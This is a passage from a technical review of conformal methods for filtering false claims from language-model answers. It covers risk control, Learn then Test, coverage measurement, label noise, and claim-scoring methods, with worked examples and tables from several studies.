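To calibrate an average, the procedure needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a filtered answer is. The simplest recipe comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works for any loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. If L_i(t) is the loss of calibration answer i at threshold t, and no loss can exceed B, the recipe picks the lowest threshold for which

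$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Because the new answer's loss is unknown, adding B treats it as the largest possible. The threshold is therefore at least as high as the one a user would pick if they knew that loss. A higher threshold can't increase the loss, and under exchangeability the new answer is no more likely than any other to be the worst of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α.

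If the loss is 1 when an answer contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, this is the ordinary procedure for the strict target. In the earlier example with nine calibration answers, one answer still contains a false claim at a threshold of 0.70, so the formula gives (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, the maximum allowed.

The number of false claims kept also falls steadily, as does a weighted total that counts some errors more heavily. Using either measure requires a larger B. With answers of up to 20 claims and 100 calibration answers, the worst-case term adds 20/101, or about 0.2 false claims per answer, to the estimate. A user who wants an average below 0.5 must therefore bring the calibration average down to about 0.3.

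Deleting a true claim, by contrast, can raise the share of false claims among those kept, as it does in the table of ten claims when the number kept falls from six to five. Dividing by the original number of claims would avoid this problem because that number is fixed. But a filter that kept only two of 20 claims, both false, would then have a loss of just 10%.

The recipe can fail badly if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some such losses, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target. The recipe selects the lowest threshold where the average calibration loss is small enough. If that average stays near the limit over a wide range of thresholds, chance alone can push it below the limit at one of them, and the recipe will select that threshold.

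Their repair is to replace each answer's loss at a threshold with the highest loss it has at that threshold or any above it. This restores the guarantee but deletes more claims. Prinster and colleagues take the average first and then require it to stay below the limit at every higher threshold:

$$q = \inf\left\{t : \text{for every } t' \ge t,\ \frac{\sum_i L_i(t') + B}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\}$$

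Averaging across answers before finding the peak matters because the share of false claims peaks at different thresholds in different answers. Suppose two answers have the same scores by rank, and each contains one false claim, ranked second in one and fifth in the other. Their shares of false claims peak at 50% and 20%, so the peaks average 35%. The average of the two shares at any single threshold is at most 25%.

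Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the repair by Angelopoulos and colleagues, often far more. The theoretical support is weaker than the measurements because the guarantee allows some excess over α and assumes smooth losses, but a share of claims jumps each time the threshold passes a claim's score.

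Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a bound that needs no smoothness but requires independent answers, a fixed grid of thresholds and one setting that is always safe, which for a claim filter is deleting everything. The possible excess over the target error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration answers. With 1,000 calibration answers and 101 candidate thresholds, the excess is at most about 7.5 percentage points, so a user aiming for 10% error could be sure only of staying within 17.5%. This is a worst case, and Angelopoulos obtains much smaller excesses for losses that cross the limit cleanly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess for any loss with a fixed maximum.

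### Testing thresholds one by one

A different approach treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues start from the assumption that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true average loss exceeds α. They reject that assumption only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under it. The thresholds that pass form a certified set, and the user can choose any of them, usually the lowest. The guarantee is

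$$P\big(R(q) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where R(q) is the average loss on future answers and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set was misleading. This is stronger than a guarantee that averages over calibration sets, because with δ = 0.1 at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a filter that meets the target in long-run use. It also makes no demand on the shape of the loss.

The cost is a safety margin. One simple test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, passes a threshold if the calibration average is below α by at least

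$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 400 answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a 10% target requires a calibration average of at most 4.6%. With 100 answers, the margin is 10.7 points, so no threshold can meet a 10% target, even if the filter keeps no false claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter inequality, but under any version, a small calibration set means deleting more claims.

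Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds, controls this risk but widens the margin. Starting at the highest threshold, working downwards and stopping at the first failure avoids the need for a correction, because the search can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes by mistake. The order must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. In tests by Prinster and colleagues, Learn then Test met its targets but kept fewer true claims than their own method.

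*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) describes a filter for facts extracted from drug labels and radiology reports, with limits of 5% and 10% on the share of false items. The filter uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the limit in the calibration data, without adjusting for the size of the calibration set. The share in that set can be lower than the true share by chance, so this rule alone doesn't justify the stated bound on future items.

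### What looser targets gained in tests

Mohri and Hashimoto repeated their experiments with a standard of 70% true claims for biographies, 90% for search questions and 80% for mathematics. The filters deleted fewer claims than under the strict standard, but the two researchers describe the gains as small. The ranking argument above may explain why. A search answer, for instance, benefits only if at least nine true claims score higher than its highest-scoring false claim. Fifty answers per dataset were also too few to measure a small gain precisely.

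Allowing a fixed amount of error made a larger difference for text about images. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfLVLM, a claim filter for models that describe images. It adds up a penalty for each error in an answer, and the user sets the highest total to tolerate. Removing claims never raises this total, so the usual calibration on safe thresholds works.

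One test used 500 chest X-rays and MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes radiology reports. GPT-4o compared each claim with a physician's report. A claim that contradicted the physician added 3 to the report's error total, an implausible claim that the physician didn't mention added 2, and a plausible one added 1. The median total before filtering was 7. With α = 0.1, raising the tolerated total from 0 to 3 cut the share of empty reports by more than half.

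The total of 3 allows either three plausible statements that the physician didn't make, some of which may well be correct, or one direct contradiction, such as reporting a collapsed lung that the physician had ruled out. A hospital could disallow contradictions by giving them a penalty of 4, though the filter would then delete more claims.

Results were similar for descriptions of everyday photographs. Before filtering, three-quarters of the descriptions by Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had at least ten claims, and more than half had a total penalty of 3 or more, counting 3 for each invented object and 1 for any other error. Even with the looser standard, a tolerance of 3 at α = 0.1, filtering removed most of the text and left the median description with four claims.

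### IntroConformal and the average share of false claims

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) apply Learn then Test to image descriptions to limit the average share of false claims. In their better scoring method, they ask the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true of the image and use the probability it gives to "Yes" as the score. They calibrate on 400 answers with α = δ = 0.1.

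The nominal limit on the average share of false claims is 10%, but the guaranteed limit is 17%. The procedure tests up to 20,000 thresholds, each with the 5.4-point margin, and picks the lowest one that passes. Correcting for that many tests widens the margin to 12.4 points. No threshold could meet a 10% limit with a margin that large, so Atabuzzaman and colleagues keep the smaller margin and add the 7-point difference to the limit. The average share of false claims in future answers is then at most 17%, with at least 90% probability over calibration sets. They could have guaranteed 10% by searching downwards over a fixed grid of thresholds and stopping at the first failure, though this might have deleted more claims.

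The guarantee is also weaker than "83% of the surviving claims are true", because empty answers count as having no false claims. If a quarter of the answers are empty, the others could average nearly 23% false claims and the guarantee would still hold. The measured averages were much lower, between 0.3% and 7.5% across nine combinations of task and model.

The table below shows the share of empty answers for descriptions of everyday photographs, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues report them.

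| Model | ConfLVLM | IntroConformal, "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% |

The two columns appear to use different error targets, so this isn't a clean comparison of scorers. For the first three models, the claim-level figures given for ConfLVLM match those Li and colleagues published for their strict target. The looser target can't explain the whole difference, though, because Atabuzzaman and colleagues also calibrated two weaker scorers to the average-share target, and on LLaVA-1.5 those left 64% and 74% of answers empty.

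On LLaVA-1.5 they also measured the strict standard: 91% of IntroConformal's answers contained no false claim, against 90% for ConfLVLM. The new scorer thus matched the strict coverage with far fewer empty answers, at least on these 100 test images, although its guarantee didn't cover the strict standard. IntroConformal's average share of false claims was 5.4%, but the false claims were all in the 9% of answers that contained an error, where on average about 60% of the surviving claims were false.

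### Which target suits which use

The strict target makes sense when someone will act on an answer without checking it and a single error could cause harm. In discharge instructions, for example, one wrong dose can hurt the patient even if every other sentence is correct. The strict target also suits chains of reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In these cases, a short answer or none is often better than a long one with an unknown error. But in an answer of 20 or more claims, the strict target will probably delete many of them unless about 99.5% of the model's claims are already correct.

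A fixed allowance of false claims per answer suits text that an expert will edit anyway. A radiologist who checks every draft against the image can strike out one or two unsupported remarks, but an empty draft saves no time. Errors should be weighted by the harm they can do, so that a single serious error exceeds the allowance. A fixed allowance is also more lenient on short answers, because one false claim in three counts the same as one in 30.

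In practice, requiring a minimum share of claims to be true does little for short answers, and one false claim ranked near the top for confidence can cancel the benefit. This target still adjusts for length, which is why it seems a natural choice for reports of very different sizes.

Limiting the average share of wrong claims suits large collections of claims that people use one at a time, such as a database of extracted facts or a list of leads for a journalist to verify. If 5% of 10,000 entries are wrong, the owner can plan for 500 corrections, and it matters little which documents they came from. The limit is less suitable for a patient who reads one answer, because the patient can learn little from the average about whether that answer is among the bad ones.

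## How coverage is measured, and what the measurements show

Researchers measure coverage on answers whose claims already have labels. They split these answers at random into two parts, choose a threshold on the first part, use it to filter the second, and count how many filtered answers contain no false claim. The count from a single split depends heavily on chance, so they repeat the process with new random splits, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and average the results.

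Repeating this at several targets gives a curve of measured coverage against target coverage. If the filter's guarantee holds, the curve lies on or just above the diagonal. At the lowest targets, the curve is flat, and its height is the share of answers that had no false claims before filtering.

### What random splits can test

A curve on the diagonal is weaker evidence than it looks. Random splitting makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable, so the theorem holds for them however strange the answers are. If no two safe thresholds tie, the average coverage over all possible splits is exactly the k/(n+1) from the proof, which anyone can calculate before labelling any claims. Answers with no false claims do tie, but the ties affect this average only when such answers are common enough to meet the target by themselves.

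*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports measured coverage close to what the formula predicts. The experiments use two language models and three sets of 60 questions, with each split using 30 answers for calibration and 30 for testing. The formula predicts an average coverage of 28/31, or 90.3%, at a 90% target and 30/31, or 96.8%, at a 95% target. Over 100 splits, measured coverage for the six combinations of model and dataset ranged from 88.7% to 91.3% at the 90% target and from 95.8% to 97.2% at the 95% target. Differences of this size are normal with 100 random splits instead of all possible ones.

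A curve far from the diagonal therefore points to a mistake in the code or to many ties. Random splits can't test whether the labels are right or whether the threshold will still work on next month's questions. Testing the threshold this way requires answers from a different source than the calibration set. Chen and colleagues, for example, calibrated on one model's answers and filtered another's.

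Splitting the same 50 answers a thousand different ways doesn't add data. To check the one threshold in use, a user has to label fresh answers. If the threshold's true coverage is 80%, the coverage measured on 25 fresh answers will usually be within about 16 percentage points of that figure, and the coverage measured on 1,000 will usually be within about 2.5 points.

### The 2024 experiment with GPT-4

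Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: names of people from FActScore, real Google searches from Natural Questions, and competition-style problems from MATH. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers labelled the claims by hand. They split each set in half 1,000 times. Average coverage followed the target closely. Coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce (about 11 points at an 80% target and 7 at 90%).

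To measure how many claims remained after filtering, they used a leave-one-out test. They set one answer aside, calibrated on the other 49, filtered the held-out answer, and repeated this for all 50. The results below are for the scorer that counts how many newly generated answers support a claim.

| Answers | Free of false claims before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
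| Biographies (FActScore) | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | About 75% | About 15 points higher | About a quarter |
| Mathematics (MATH) | About 75% | About 15 points higher | About 10% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures: from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for search questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics. The larger gain in mathematics may come from a stricter target. The two starting points for biographies, 25% and 30%, can't both be exact, but with 50 biographies the 5-point gap is only two or three answers, and it is smaller than the sampling error of about 12 points either way.

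Mohri and Hashimoto set the 80% coverage by choosing an α of 0.2. With 49 calibration answers, the procedure then picks the 40th smallest safe threshold, and exactly 40 of the 50 answers pass. The researchers measured how many claims had to be removed to reach that coverage. The loss was much greater for biographies than for mathematics, partly because far more of the biographies contained a false claim to begin with.

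The share of claims removed, shown in the table, also combines deletions of true and false claims. Suppose a biography has ten claims, three of them false, and the filter removes five. If those five include all three false claims, the reader loses two of the seven true ones. If they include just one false claim, the reader loses four true ones and still sees two false ones. The share removed is 50% in both cases.

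Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Why empty answers raise coverage

Because empty answers count as covered, coverage can be much higher than the share of non-empty answers with no false claims. If c is the coverage and e is the share of answers that are empty, that share is

$$\frac{c-e}{1-e}$$

Chen and colleagues call this share non-vacuous empirical factuality. When coverage is 90% and 60% of answers are empty, the share is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Someone who receives a non-empty answer then has a one-in-four chance of reading at least one false claim.

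| Empty answers | Non-empty answers with no false claims, at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the filter reaches 90% coverage even though every answer with any text in it contains a false claim.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows that this problem occurs in practice with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model searched for documents up to three times per question before answering. One of the datasets, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require facts from more than one document.

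| Dataset | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | Surviving claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% | 89.0% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% | 87.1% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% | 88.0% |
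| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 89.6% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

On Natural Questions, raising the coverage target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from about 65% to 10%. The remaining answers were hardly more reliable than before, and a smaller share of their claims had support. Nearly all the gain in coverage came from empty answers.

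The likely cause is the scorer, which rates a claim by how closely the claim resembles a retrieved document that also resembles the question. A false claim can resemble a relevant document as closely as a true one. At the 95% target, a claim has to score at least as high as the highest-scoring false claim in the whole calibration set. On Natural Questions, few claims scored that high, and about one in six of those was still unsupported. The same scorer separated true claims from false ones much better on TriviaQA, where a stricter target did make the surviving answers more reliable.

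The figures for non-empty answers are averages over splits, so a split with one surviving answer counts as much as a split with six. The formula above pools the answers from all splits instead. At the 95% target, coverage was 97.2% on HotpotQA and 96.4% on Natural Questions, and with these values the formula gives 74% and 63% of non-empty answers fully supported, compared with 78.5% and 71.7% in the table. None of these figures is precise, because each split had only about three non-empty answers.

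The filter met the 95% coverage target on all three datasets, but the share of claims it kept was seven times as large on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions. A chart of coverage alone would not show this difference.

### Measures of usefulness

Chen and colleagues report several measures alongside coverage, including power, the average share of an answer's true claims that the filter keeps. Retention is the share of all claims kept, so correctly deleting a false claim lowers retention but not power. If an answer has seven true claims and three false ones, and the filter keeps four of the true and one of the false, retention is 50% and power is 4/7, or 57%. Another measure, the false positive rate, is the share of false claims kept, here one in three.

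Power gives all true claims equal weight, although some matter much more than others. An answer that says only that Lincoln was the 16th president does not help someone who asked where he was born. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure sufficient correctness, the share of answers that contain enough correct information for a reader to answer the question. They use gpt-5-nano to judge each answer, giving it the question and a reference text.

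The table applies the measures to four possible filtered answers to the question of where Lincoln was born.

| Filtered answer | Covered? | Non-empty? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing) | Yes | No | No |
| Lincoln was the 16th US president. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lincoln was born in Kentucky. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lincoln was born in Kentucky and died in 1866. | No | Yes | Yes |

The last answer gives the right birthplace but the wrong year of death (Lincoln died in 1865), so it can be sufficient without being covered. A high sufficiency score therefore doesn't establish coverage. The score is also harder to interpret for biographies, because the judge has to decide how much information a paragraph about someone's life needs.

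A filtered answer can be insufficient because the filter deleted something essential or because the model never wrote it. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues define conditional sufficient correctness, which considers only questions where the unfiltered answer was sufficient:

$$\text{conditional sufficient correctness} = \frac{\text{number of sufficient filtered answers}}{\text{number of sufficient unfiltered answers}}$$

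If 80 of 100 unfiltered answers are sufficient and 40 are still sufficient after filtering, sufficient correctness is 40%. The conditional version is 50%, because filtering made half of the sufficient answers insufficient. The formula assumes that filtering never makes an insufficient answer sufficient, which is reasonable for a method that only deletes claims.

Chen and colleagues tested filters on 601 biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions, at coverage targets from 75% to 95%. The models were given a reference text for each answer, such as the subject's Wikipedia page. This made the task easier than Mohri and Hashimoto's, in which GPT-4 had to answer from memory. Because the information needed for a good answer was always available, an empty answer is a failure of the system.

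Even so, the filters became much less useful at strict targets. On biographies, every scorer had low power at the higher targets, and Chen and colleagues say usefulness fell mainly because of empty answers. Switching scorers helped somewhat but did not remove the problem.

At a 95% target, conditional sufficient correctness matched or exceeded the plain version for every model family. It can never be lower, because both measures have the same numerator and the conditional one divides it by a smaller or equal number. Chen and colleagues take this pattern in the Llama models as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content, but the pattern doesn't support that conclusion. The gap between the two measures depends on how many answers were inadequate before filtering. The damage done by the filter is the difference between the conditional score and 100%.

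### Who decides which claims are true

Each of these measures depends on labels, and researchers have used very different rules to assign them.

| Study | Labeller | Evidence | Treatment of doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | The two researchers | Google searches | Subjective claims count as true, unverifiable ones as false |
| Chen and colleagues, biographies | gpt-5-nano | The subject's Wikipedia page | Ambiguous claims count as false |
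| *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | The model that wrote the answer | Retrieved documents and a reference answer | Irrelevant and unverifiable claims count as false |

The guarantee depends on which claims the labeller judges correct, so a 90% target means something different under each labelling rule. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) makes its rule explicit. An automatic checker scores how well the reference supports each claim, and the claim counts as correct if its score passes a fixed cut-off, β. This cut-off is separate from the threshold that the filter uses to delete claims. With a more lenient β, more claims count as correct, so a filter can keep more text and still reach 90% measured coverage.

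In mathematics, a language model can write the evidence used to label claims. Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano write background knowledge for each MATH problem, then label the claims using that text and the official answer.

### How well labellers agree

To check gpt-5-nano's labels, Chen and colleagues asked two graduate students to label 200 claims from biographies. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the two students' labels matched each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as a single human annotator.

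Two people given the same task disagreed on 54 of 200 claims, an agreement rate of 73%. Raw agreement can make labels look better than they are, because labellers often agree by chance when most claims are true. Two people who each marked a random 80% of claims as true would agree 68% of the time.

To check labels for image descriptions and scanned invoices, Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one person review 372 claims that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had already labelled. The reviewer agreed with 86% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because there was only one reviewer, the check doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

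These rates apply to single claims, but coverage applies to whole answers. If two labellers had an 86% chance of agreeing on each claim, independent of the other claims, they would agree on all five claims in a short answer only 47% of the time. Agreement on filtered answers is probably higher, because the claims that survive filtering tend to be clearer.

### What label errors do to the filter

Random labelling errors mostly make the filter remove more text rather than lower coverage, and they can keep answers short however good the model is. Suppose every claim a model writes is true, but the labeller marks a random 5% of claims as false. For 90% of answers to contain no claim labelled false, the filter can leave only two claims in each answer. The same limit applies to a model whose claims are each 95% reliable, because the procedure treats a true claim labelled false like any other false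 claim. With 1% of labels wrong, ten claims can stay.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of labeling errors by flipping a random share of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday photographs. They recalibrated the filter on the altered labels and checked its results against the original labels, averaging over 20 repetitions. Their filter limits the average share of false claims, so some false claims can remain.

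| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average share of false claims | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | Under 0.1% | 77% |

When just 5% of the labels were wrong, the threshold rose only slightly, but the share of empty answers more than doubled. High-scoring claims are mostly true, so random flips turn more of them from true to false than from false to true. The filter then appears to let errors through, and the procedure raises the threshold to compensate.

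*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different task, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better and declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels. The error rate among accepted judgements stayed below the 10% limit, but at the highest noise level many setups accepted almost no cases.

Theoretical work on ordinary conformal prediction is consistent with this. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that coverage typically stays at or above the target when calibration labels are noisy, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives a "coverage inflation factor", which determines how far the actual coverage of the correct labels departs from the target. The size of this factor depends on the kind of errors in the labels.

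Language models make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. A labeller that tends to accept plausible falsehoods will mark as true the same false claims that a scorer rates highly, and this lowers the threshold. Suppose the labeller passes 90 of 100 filtered answers, but nine of those contain a false claim it missed, and four of the ten it fails contain no false claims. Measured coverage is 90%, but true coverage is 81 + 4, or 85%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias could make the threshold too low, but their experiment with random flips doesn't test for it.

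There is reason to expect such bias. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* tested a range of automatic checkers, including prompted language models, on summaries. All did substantially worse when surface features of the text didn't give away the answer. Some checkers' scores changed more after harmless rewording than after the correction of a factual error, and adding sentences with no content could raise the scores most checkers gave.

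Self-grading also makes it harder to compare models. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from Meta) and GPT-4o-mini each labelled their own answers. On HotpotQA at the 95% target, 91% of Llama's non-empty answers were labelled fully supported, compared with 78% of GPT-4o-mini's. Llama's higher figure may reflect better answers or more lenient grading.

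The most direct safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the filtered answers. If true coverage is near 90%, an estimate from 100 answers will usually be within six percentage points of it. The checkers only need to label the surviving claims, so this takes less work than labelling 100 full answers for calibration.

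## Experiments on ways of scoring claims

A claim filter can reach its target coverage with any scorer, but the number of true claims it keeps depends on how well the scorer ranks them above false ones.

| Claim | True? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Curie co-discovered polonium | Yes | 0.85 | 0.80 |
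| Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Curie died in Paris | No | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Curie was born in 1869 | No | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Curie was born in 1867 and died in the French Alps, so the claims about her birth year and place of death are false. Removing both takes a threshold of 0.40 with scorer A and 0.85 with scorer B. At those thresholds, the filter keeps all four true claims with scorer A but only the one about the 1903 prize with scorer B. Both filtered answers count as covered.

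Scorer B gives only one claim a badly wrong score, but that claim ranks second, so removing it also removes three true claims. Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking do no harm, because the filter deletes those claims anyway.

### The scorers and what they cost

The scorer that takes the least computation uses a claim's position in the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto give the j-th of n claims a score of n − j, so earlier claims score higher. This ordering has some basis, since Min and colleagues found that biographies became less accurate towards the end. But a threshold on this score deletes the same number of claims from the end of every answer, whether the subject is a president or an obscure athlete.

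A second option is to ask a language model how confident it is in each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto collect these ratings in the same call that splits the answer, so they don't need a separate one. They reserve 1 for obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The rating therefore partly measures how well known a fact is. Models also tend to repeat the same few numbers, which leaves many claims tied. Emmenegger and colleagues break these ties by replacing each rating with a random number within 0.01 of it.

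For frequency scoring, Mohri and Hashimoto generate five new answers to the same question. GPT-4 then compares the claims with each new answer, giving a claim 1 if the answer supports it, −1 if the answer contradicts it and 0 if the answer is unrelated to it. This takes ten extra model calls per answer. It can also miss an error the model has learned firmly, because the same error may appear in all five new answers.

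A method that needs less computation uses the probabilities a language model computes for every option when it chooses each word or part of a word. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) give the model a list of claims and ask for a single letter, T or F, for each. A claim's score is the probability the model assigns to T. One short call covers the whole list, and the scores are finer-grained than ratings the model states. The method only works if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

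Entailment scorers compare a claim with a reference text, such as a Wikipedia page or a retrieved document. They use a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues test three versions:

- Document entailment compares the claim with the whole reference at once.
- Conservative entailment compares it with each sentence. A single contradiction counts against the claim, and a claim without contradictions still needs at least one supporting sentence.
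- Average entailment takes the mean over all sentences that support or contradict the claim.

An entailment model can also label the calibration claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* points out that this is a separate task from scoring. The labeller can use a reference answer that exists only for the calibration questions, but the scorer must also work on new questions, so it can use a reference only if the system has one for every question.

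The oracle, which uses the true labels as scores, serves only as an upper limit for comparison, since it requires checking every claim first.

| Scorer | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the claims | None |
| Stated confidence | A language model | None if the splitting call includes it, otherwise one call |
| Frequency | A language model | Five new answers and five comparisons |
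| Token probability | A model that reveals its probabilities | One call with one letter per claim |
| Entailment | A reference text and a small model | One comparison per claim, or one per claim and sentence |
| Oracle | The true labels | A full check of every claim |

### How Mohri and Hashimoto's scorers ranked

Mohri and Hashimoto compared frequency, stated-confidence and oracle scores with two baselines, random and position scores, on their three sets of 50 GPT-4 answers. Frequency gave the most promising results of the practical scorers. Stated confidence also offered a reasonable balance between coverage and deleted claims.

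Because Mohri and Hashimoto broke the frequency scorer's ties with stated confidence, some of its advantage may come from the confidence ratings.

They also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its own answer, divided by the number of claims. This makes the filter delete a similar share of every answer, which some users may prefer, but it deleted more claims on average. A likely reason is that ranks don't reflect how reliable the whole answer is. The lowest-ranked claim about Lincoln gets the same low score as the lowest-ranked claim about an unknown athlete, even if the Lincoln claim is almost certainly true.

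### Prompts, references and model size

Chen and colleagues tested a much wider range of scorers on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. Their language-model scorers ranged from 135 million to about 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tried 16 prompts, one for each combination of four choices: a numeric or a yes-or-no rating, one rating or the average of five, with or without written reasoning, and with or without highlighting the supporting evidence.

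Numeric ratings reliably beat yes-or-no ratings, and the advantage was especially clear in mathematics. The calibration procedure may explain this, because a single yes-or-no rating has only two possible scores. If more than about 10% of the calibration answers contain a false claim rated "yes", a 90% target puts the threshold at the "yes" score, and a filter that keeps only claims above the threshold deletes every claim.

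Averaging five ratings also helped consistently, but took roughly five times as much compute. Written reasoning and highlighted evidence helped some models at some targets, but not consistently.

Giving the scorer the reference text improved the results further. With Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the filter kept more true claims on the mathematics dataset at every target and left fewer answers empty at the strict targets. Chen and colleagues saw similar gains with three other scorers and on the other two datasets, although the gains were modest for SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest scorer in this test. The labeller used the same references, so some of the improvement may come from closer agreement with the labeller rather than better judgement of the facts.

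Larger models were not reliably better scorers. On biographies, the filter kept more true claims as the Llama models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The SmolLM2 models showed no such pattern, and larger Qwen3 models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. At a 95% target, answers filtered with Qwen3-0.6B were sufficient for the reader about as often as those filtered with the 32-billion-parameter version. This may be because scoring a claim against a supplied reference depends more on comparing two texts than on factual knowledge. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how well the largest current models would score claims.

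### Small entailment models

For biographies, document entailment matched or beat the language models' confidence ratings on Chen and colleagues' measures. The entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, has only 184 million parameters. Comparing a claim about someone's life with that person's Wikipedia page is close to the task such models are trained to do.

On mathematics problems, by contrast, confidence ratings kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty than document entailment did, although with some models document entailment more often left enough information to solve the problem. A step in a calculation can follow from the background text without being stated there, and recognising this takes some mathematical reasoning. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that small entailment models match or outperform language-model scorers is therefore too broad.

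They also say that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation, but their own estimates show a smaller saving. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to process 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models work with).

| Model | Operations | Relative to DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (document entailment) | 0.49 trillion | 1 |
| RoBERTa (sentence entailment) | 1.6 trillion | 3 |
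| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 trillion | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 trillion | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 150 trillion | 306 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 exceeds a ratio of 100, and Chen and colleagues did not test it as a scorer. The saving is about 29-fold against gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two language-model scorers in their efficiency comparison. Rating each claim five times with gpt-oss-20b would raise the saving to nearly 150-fold. Even a 29-fold saving makes entailment attractive for biographies, since DeBERTa left about as many answers non-empty and sufficient as gpt-oss-20b did in that comparison.

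### Conformal-RAG and retrieval signals

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the language model before it answers. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, reuse those documents to score the claims. Their method, Conformal-RAG, represents the question, the claims and the documents as lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This measure, called cosine similarity, is at most 1. For question x, claim c and documents d₁ to d_m, the score is

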